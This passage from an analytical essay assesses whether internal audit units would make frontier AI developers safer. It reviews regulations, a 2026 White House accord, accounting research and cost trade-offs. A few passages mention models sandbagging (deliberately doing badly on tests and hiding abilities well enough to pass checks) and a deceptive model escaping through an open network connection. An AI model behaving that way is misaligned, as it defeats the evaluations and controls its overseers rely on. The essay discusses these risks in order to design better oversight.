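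Read literally, "risk management processes" would include an AI developer's process for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the rule does not specify which risks auditors must cover, so a company whose auditors looked only at financial risks could probably satisfy the exchange.

The rule makes little difference to the companies in the table. Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all trade on Nasdaq, which has no such requirement. The New York exchange also lets foreign companies such as Alibaba follow their home countries' rules instead. The large Nasdaq companies still have financial audit units, partly because US law requires them to report on their controls over financial reporting. No equivalent law requires them to report on their controls over dangerous models, so they have less reason to extend the audits to safety.

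### The EU Code of Practice

Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring internal audit of safety. Under it, a company should assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks from its models: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance. These are nearly the same as the roles of the board and the three lines. Those responsible for assurance tell the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk are adequate.

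The Code gives a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit as examples of who might be responsible for assurance. A committee could also be responsible, and a company can use an "equivalent" to an internal audit function. A developer could therefore satisfy Commitment 8 without a unit called internal audit. It would have trouble doing so with a risk team alone, because supporting managers and giving assurance about them are separate responsibilities.

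Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8. Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while the others have to show it another way.

The signature is therefore a reason to expect some arrangement for safety assurance at five of the nine companies, and at xAI, but it does not prove that the arrangement works or even exists yet. Signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but may publish only summaries, so the regulator may already have the answers for several entries the table marks "unknown".

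### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it. Internal audit would be one such practice, but a company could name a compliance officer instead.

The law also requires large developers to let employees report certain dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an executive, the company does not have to show that executive the report. This reporting helps a board learn about problems that worry staff, though nobody has to check whether the reports are true.

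California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. The fine would give a company a legal reason to keep a commitment to have internal auditors review every evaluation once a year, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave that commitment out of the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It too relies on published frameworks and does not require an internal audit function. Congress has not required one either. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

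### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. Mascellino describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures.

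Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of that text, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls on each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
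- An internal team, which the company must "empower", to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, to receive their reports, and to ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

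The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a clause in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

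### Would the internal team be internal audit?

The internal team's task is close to that of an internal audit function, since the team would test whether controls work and follow up on repairs. The layer about the board committee also refers to "internal and external auditors", and the internal auditors can only be the members of this team. The committee would receive their reports, so the team would have a way to reach the board.

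The text that Free Press Journal quotes does not specify who appoints or dismisses the team's leader, who sets the team's budget, or who decides what it examines, which are most of what makes such a route reliable. Suppose a developer has ten people check its controls under its chief safety officer, who edits their reports before the board committee sees them. This seems to satisfy the accord, but the team is part of management and belongs to the second line.

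The accord lists "the teams operating the controls" separately from the auditors, which implies that they are different people. So the text seems to rule out the most obvious conflict of interest, people auditing controls they run, but to permit the auditors to work for an executive who is responsible for those controls.

The word "ensure" causes another problem. Auditors confirm that managers have repaired a fault, and tell the board if they have not. A team that has to ensure the repair may end up directing it and later auditing its own work. A company could avoid this by making a named manager responsible for each repair and having the team check the result.

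The team's scope is also narrower than a full internal audit function's. Its job is to check the monitoring of models and the controls that stop them from breaking into other systems. Under the accord, its job does not include checking whether a release decision was sensible, whether a board paper was accurate, or whether staff feel able to object. It also does not clearly cover the theft of model weights by outsiders.

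A developer can still use the accord to set up a real internal audit function. The board committee would need to appoint the team's leader and approve its plan and budget, and the developer could widen the scope at the same time. If the developer published the charter rather than only announcing the team, outsiders could tell which kind of team it had created.

### The December dates

The September text contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* and points out that they remain voluntary. The right-hand column below is a guess at the least a company could do and still claim to have met each commitment.

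| Deadline | Commitment | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give some of its safety staff a new title |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for work that starts months later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Publish a plan with distant dates |
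| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down what it already does |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord | Try to arrange a meeting |

The companies only aim to hold the board committee's meeting by the end of January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim to have" it by then.

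The White House's wording also makes the internal team look less like internal audit. In September, the team's job was to check whether monitoring worked. In December, the White House said the purpose of both the team and the external auditor was "to monitor model safety". A team that monitors models is running a control, which someone else would have to audit. The wording may just be loose drafting in a short statement, but a company that preferred an ordinary safety team could cite it.

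A company that waited for the December meeting had four weeks to form its internal audit team, which is very little time to recruit a chief audit executive. Most companies will probably have to start with people they already employ. Under the IIA's 12-month rule, a researcher who moved from the evaluation team to internal audit on 31 December 2026 should not give assurance on that team's evaluations until the end of 2027.

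The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The team is due a month before the minimum standards for controls, so at first it may have to test controls against the company's existing safety framework. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by 31 January. A team formed on the last permitted day would have only 31 days before then, and even an urgent audit takes six to eight weeks. At its first meeting, the committee would therefore hear mostly what managers had told the team and what the team planned to test. The external auditor may have nothing to report by then either because, as Stan notes, that work has no completion date.

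The White House statement, as the Jerusalem Post reports it, does not mention any team that a company has already formed. Some companies may have set one up without announcing it, and those that already had suitable people could easily have done so since September.

### Reactions to the accord

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets AI companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. He is right about the internal team at least, because the quoted text would not stop a company with thousands of employees from appointing a team of two. Desai's complaint that the accord does not define "independent" for outside assessors also applies to the internal team.

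Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He told NPR, in remarks quoted by Duball, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm from AI. In his view, that race drives developers to make unsafe decisions, and the American public suffers the consequences. Defining the internal team better would not address his objection, because even an independent unit would report to a board that faces the same competition.

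Libertarians have been more welcoming. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can also change a voluntary arrangement faster than Congress can change a law. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already made the AI proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

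Trump defended self-policing by saying that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models. That is a reasonable argument for having auditors inside the company, who can spend months learning how its systems work, but it gives little reason to let management choose and supervise them, since auditors can know the models equally well whoever they report to.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Microsoft, which did not sign, wants to go further. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining rigorous internal evaluation, assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing, which would be mandatory before the release of the most advanced models. Microsoft sells AI and competes with several of the signatories, so it has an interest in the outcome of such rules. The internal evaluation it proposes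 could mean tests by a safety team or checks by auditors, and only the auditors would have to be independent of management.

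## Whether internal audit would make AI development safer

Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit at an AI developer. Auditors could identify safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact for whistleblowers. Whether this would make AI development safer depends on four claims:

1. Safety processes fail in ways that someone inside the company could detect.
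2. Internal auditors would detect a good share of those failures.
3. Their findings would reach someone able and willing to act.
4. The gain in safety would exceed the cost in delay and false comfort.

Modest shortfalls at each step add up. Suppose a developer has 20 serious weaknesses in its safety controls. If an insider could detect 14 of them, auditors find seven of those and managers repair five of the seven, the company has removed only a quarter of its weaknesses. These numbers are invented because there seem to be no measurements from an AI developer.

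### Failures an insider could detect

The security incidents of 2026 support the claim that insiders could detect many failures. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet when the company believed they were not, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover some of its riskiest tests. Anyone with access could have found either problem by checking.

The best objection is that insiders may also be unable to see the most dangerous failures. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and an auditor reading the logs would have no advantage over the evaluator who ran it. Schuett suggests that auditors take some of a model's evaluation results and try to predict the rest. If they predict poorly, the company should be cautious about assuming that test results hold outside the laboratory. This check is useful, but a model that consistently hid an ability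 could pass it.

Detection also cannot help if a board knowingly releases a risky model to keep up with a competitor. So the claim holds for ordinary lapses but is doubtful for the dangers people fear most. Ordinary lapses still matter because one of them, such as an open connection, could let a deceptive model escape.

### Studies of internal audit's effects

Most of the evidence on whether auditors find problems comes from accounting, where researchers can compare hundreds of companies. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) combined six features of each audit unit into a quality score and compared it with two signs that managers may have adjusted the accounts to make profits look better: unusual accruals (sums that a company records before cash changes hands) and profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Companies with higher-scoring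 audit units showed less of both. Neither sign proves manipulation, since a company can narrowly beat a forecast by luck.

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, call this earlier evidence "mixed". They suggest this is because researchers combine a unit's features into one score, which lets skill make up for a lack of independence when it may not in practice. They surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at large US companies about the 2009 financial year. They measured competence crudely, by the average hourly cost of the unit's work, and independence partly by whether the audit committee or management had more influence over the unit. Competence and independence were associated with better financial reporting only when a unit had both. If the same is true of safety, an AI developer would gain little from independent auditors who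 cannot understand an evaluation, or from skilled ones whose budget the head of research controls.

*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) analyzed 1,398 yearly observations of 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. Misconduct meant credible allegations of intentional illegal acts by executives, such as fraud or bribery, drawn from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits. It occurred in 9.9% of the observations. A company whose audit unit scored one standard deviation above average for quality (better than about five in six companies, if scores follow a bell curve) was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct than an average company.

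Ege found this link for auditors' competence but not for their objectivity, which seems to conflict with Abbott and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the researchers measured independence differently. Ege's data covered the unit's reporting relationship with the audit committee. Abbott and colleagues avoided relying on the formal reporting line because 96% of audit heads in an earlier survey said they reported to the committee, so the line may be largely ceremonial. A reporting line that nearly every company has cannot explain why some have more misconduct than others.

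It is also hard to know whether good internal audit should raise or lower the number of problems a company reports. Schuett cites Lin and colleagues (2011) as evidence that internal audit strengthens controls. In their data from 214 companies, those whose auditors were better educated and followed up on earlier problems disclosed fewer serious control weaknesses. But Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018) found in *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* that companies reported more control weaknesses when their auditors and security staff got on well. These companies also detected more security incidents, including some that had already done serious harm.

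Researchers count both a fall and a rise in reported incidents in internal audit's favour. They may be right, because good auditors can prevent some problems and uncover others. But if an AI developer's reported incidents double after it hires auditors, the number alone is not enough to tell whether the company has become less safe or better at detecting incidents.

Auditors may also be too lenient about the problems that matter most. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) describes an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to call a problem a material weakness if it concerned "tone at the top", the example senior managers set, than if it concerned a specific process. An AI developer's auditors might likewise report a missing signature but be lenient about an executive who makes it clear that launch dates come first.

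### Why well-run companies confuse the results

A well-run company may hire good auditors and also have few scandals, even if the auditors do nothing to prevent them. Suppose 80 of 100 well-run companies have a good audit unit, compared with 20 of 100 badly run ones. Suppose also that 5% of the well-run companies and 15% of the badly run ones have a scandal, whether or not they have a good unit. Seven of the 100 companies with good units would then have a scandal, compared with 13 of the 100 without. A researcher who could not tell which companies were well run might conclude that good auditors prevent nearly half of scandals.

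Ege reduced this problem by adjusting for the quality of each company's board, audit committee and external auditor, but could not adjust for factors missing from the data, such as the chief executive's honesty.

Comparing parts of the same company works better. *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) matched audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units reported a greater fall in risk and more improvement in performance. The chief executive and the year were the same for both groups, so neither can explain the difference.

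Two other explanations remain. Auditors tend to choose units where risk looks unusually high, and unusually high risk often falls on its own. The managers also rated their own units, and a manager who has spent a month answering auditors' questions may want to believe the audit was worthwhile. Carcello and colleagues found greater reductions in risk at companies that use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. Abbott and colleagues treat that practice as a threat to independence, because auditors may try to please their future bosses. Both could be right if managers give better ratings to auditors who are easy on them.

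Ege also followed companies over time. Those that committed misconduct had weaker audit units than similar companies while it was going on, and afterwards hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors. This suggests that their boards believed good auditors help, or wanted investors to think so, but it does not establish that the new auditors prevented misconduct.

Choosing at random which areas to audit would be the best way to find out whether internal audit makes AI development safer. An AI developer's audit unit can rarely cover everything in a year, so its head could audit the most dangerous areas as usual and choose randomly among those with similar, middling risk scores. A year later, someone who did not know which of these areas had been audited would test them all. Six developers could pool 60 such areas, 30 of them audited. If the tester found serious faults in six of the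 audited areas and 12 of the others, the result would be encouraging but could still be due to chance. The experiment would sacrifice little audit coverage, since the unit has to leave some areas out anyway.

*Internal audit quality and earnings management* (Ismael and Kamel, 2021) is more recent but has the same limitation as the work of Abbott and colleagues. It relies on what 115 heads of audit units at British companies reported about their own units, and people are seldom the best judges of their own department.

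### From accounting errors to rare disasters

Nobody will be able to measure directly whether internal audit prevents AI catastrophes, because they would be too rare. Ege's sample contained about 138 cases of misconduct. Six AI developers would need 233 years to provide as many yearly observations as that sample. If each developer had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, they would cause one or two in that time.

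Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how quickly a company repairs faults or how many planted faults its auditors find. But reducing small failures does not always reduce large ones. For example, a developer could get every approval signed on time and still release a model with dangerous abilities that no test revealed.

Accountants also have settled standards, like the ones used to resolve the argument at WorldCom, while AI developers mostly write their own. Schuett wrote in 2024 that methods for auditing frontier AI did not yet exist, and that they would be hard to create because good safety practice was unsettled. Auditors therefore mostly have to check whether a company follows its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

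Checks of records and access carry over best to AI developers. Auditors can check who is able to open a file, or whether a repair promised by March was made, in much the same way at a bank and at an AI developer. Ege's finding about misconduct carries over less well. An executive may hesitate to commit fraud when competent auditors are present, but a reckless release can be legal, and the executive may sincerely believe that it is safe.

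### Someone able and willing to act

At least on paper, many boards can act on what auditors tell them. Schuett notes that OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework let its board overrule senior managers on certain safety decisions, and that Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its safety framework. The study by Carcello and colleagues also offers some evidence that managers act on audit findings, since risk fell after an audit and probably would not have if they had ignored them.

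It is more doubtful whether directors would be willing to act on internal audit's warnings. Danske Bank was slow to act on its auditors' warning, and a bank gives up far less by closing a branch's accounts than an AI developer might by postponing its main product. Competition makes directors even less willing to delay a release, because a rival may launch a similar model the same week.

Whether a developer fixes a problem found by internal audit probably depends more on how much time and money the repair takes than on how serious the problem is. Few managers would refuse to close an open network connection, which takes an afternoon. If a repair would delay a launch by three months, the board has to be willing to lose money, and an audit unit cannot make it willing. Internal audit could still prevent a lot of harm through quick, inexpensive repairs alone, if the developer has many problems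 that need only such repairs.

### Schuett's three limits

Schuett acknowledges three limits of internal audit but thinks none outweighs the benefits. One is that it adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, and that correcting them could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that this delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI, because rushed releases can be expensive.

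A rough calculation supports him, though the result depends heavily on how much auditing delays releases. Suppose an audit unit costs $10 million a year and delays releases by a total of two weeks, costing the company another $200 million. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the unit is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 0.21 percentage points. Without any delay, 0.01 points would be enough. Auditors should therefore do as much of their work as possible between releases. Gomez and colleagues add that many developers already allow time for outside evaluations before a release, which should make extra checks of the model itself less disruptive.

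However, the company would pay for the whole delay but perhaps only a small part of the damage, since a bankrupt company cannot compensate everyone it has harmed. An audit unit could therefore be worthwhile for the public but a bad investment for shareholders. A delay could also help a less careful competitor. Schuett's reply holds for society as a whole if competitors face similar checks, but it is weaker if only one developer slows down.

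Senior managers may also capture the unit through informal influence. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, red teams and ethics boards. This helps, but outsiders often depend on insiders for information, so a captured unit could mislead them too. Abbott and colleagues offer a more practical test based on who actually influences the unit rather than who appears above it on the organisation chart. If the head of audit has changed the plan three times at the chief executive's request and never at the committee's, the directors can conclude that the chief executive has more influence over the unit than the committee does.

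The benefits also depend on auditors' ability, and Schuett concedes that few people seem to know both AI and internal audit. He proposes training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing, and giving both groups AI tools. This plan is sensible but slow. If competence and independence help only in combination, as Abbott and colleagues found, a unit that is still learning may achieve very little even if it is independent, and its board should expect modest conclusions for the first year or two.

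### Paperwork

People who know an audit is coming tend to produce what auditors like to see. Auditors like records, so an evaluation team might spend an afternoon writing up a test when it could have run another one. Over several years, a developer could end up keeping excellent records of mediocre evaluations.

Schuett worries that staff will tick boxes to satisfy a safety framework without achieving its purpose. He wants auditors to catch this by attending meetings and interviewing people as well as reading documents. Auditors can also test controls directly, which gives better evidence than a signed checklist and may take less of the team's time.

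This reply works for good auditors but less well for busy ones, who may rely on forms because a form takes five minutes to check. A developer could limit this by recording how many hours each audit takes from the safety team and dropping requests for documents that no auditor used.

### False comfort and undeserved credit

A clean audit report can make a company less safe if directors relax too much after reading it. Suppose a board considers 100 releases, 20 of them have a serious safety flaw, and the directors catch half of those 20 by asking their own questions. In the table, auditors and directors are assumed to catch flaws independently of one another.

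| What happens | Flawed releases caught |
|---|---|
| Directors ask questions and there are no auditors | 10 of 20 |
| Auditors catch half, and directors keep asking | 15 of 20 |
| Auditors catch half, and directors stop asking | 10 of 20 |
| Auditors catch 30%, and directors stop asking | 6 of 20 |

A mediocre audit unit with a trusting board is worse than no unit. The usual proposed remedy is for auditors to state clearly what they did not test, which helps with directors who read the whole report. A better safeguard is for the board to keep its other checks whatever the auditors conclude, and to plant a few faults to see how many the auditors miss. Together, these two measures mostly solve the problem inside the company.

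Internal audit does much less for people outside the company. Schuett mentions a concern, attributed to Power's work on external auditing, that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than whether the audit has any substance. He accepts that the same might be true of internal audit. Yet he also gives reputation as a reason to set up an internal audit unit, since the first frontier developer to do so would probably get most of the publicity.

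The company would get that publicity when it announced the unit, before the auditors had tested anything. Customers and lawmakers could then give the company credit for years without seeing a report, because internal audit reports are normally confidential. A company could answer this objection by publishing the unit's charter, its budget, the subjects it audited and the number of overdue repairs. This information wouldn't help an attacker much if the company described the subjects broadly. Unless a developer publishes something like this, outsiders should give it little credit for merely having an audit unit.

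### The 2023 expert survey

Supporters of internal audit have sometimes cited expert opinion, since there are no results from AI developers. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Of the experts invited, 51 (55%) responded, and about half of those worked at such labs.

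All 51 respondents rated the statement that labs should have an internal audit team. Twenty-six strongly agreed, 18 somewhat agreed, four were neutral and three disagreed. The total of 86% in favour, which Schuett cited in his 2023 paper, was close to the average of 85% across all statements. Internal audit ranked 36th of the 50 statements by average strength of agreement. Third-party audits of models had much more support, with 98% in favour.

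The respondents had little reason to disagree with the statements because they did not have to choose between practices or consider what each would cost. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or less than half a minute per statement.

Two evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, rated the paper highly. One questioned whether the sample leaned towards people who already shared the field's safety priorities, and noted that respondents were agreeing in principle, without facing the trade-offs of real governance. The same evaluator also questioned how the results could support the paper's conclusion that labs need better risk governance, even if that conclusion is true.

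The survey fairly records what a small, well-informed group thought in spring 2023, but it does not show whether they would have preferred eight auditors to eight more safety researchers.

### Other uses of the same money and people

Eight auditors at $500,000 each would cost $4 million a year. A developer could instead hire eight safety researchers for that amount. By the estimates of Brundage and colleagues, the same money could alternatively buy between six and 13 basic external audits, or up to four deeper ones.

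Hiring more safety staff is the better choice when nobody understands the problem, because a researcher might invent a way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities and an auditor cannot. Auditors are more useful when someone in the company already knows about a problem but nobody has fixed it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs and reported them. Eight more safety staff emailing the same executives might not have changed much, but an audit unit that reported directly to the board could have.

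A developer can check, for each of its last ten serious safety failures, whether any employee knew about the weakness beforehand. If someone did in seven of the ten cases, the developer probably needs auditors more than researchers.

Whether a company should hire auditors or more safety researchers also depends on the size of its safety team. Eight more researchers would enlarge a team of 200 by 4%, while the first eight auditors would give the company a check it did not have. A start-up with five safety staff has few controls to audit, so it should probably hire more safety staff first and pay an outside firm for a few weeks of auditing a year.

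External audits are the better choice when the main aim is to convince outsiders, while internal auditors are better when someone has to track fixes for months.

Finding qualified people for internal audit may be harder than funding it. If the audit unit recruits the two people who best understand a developer's biological-weapons evaluation, the evaluation itself may get worse. The unit could avoid this by filling most of its posts with experienced auditors from banks or security firms and borrowing specialists as guest auditors for a few weeks a year.
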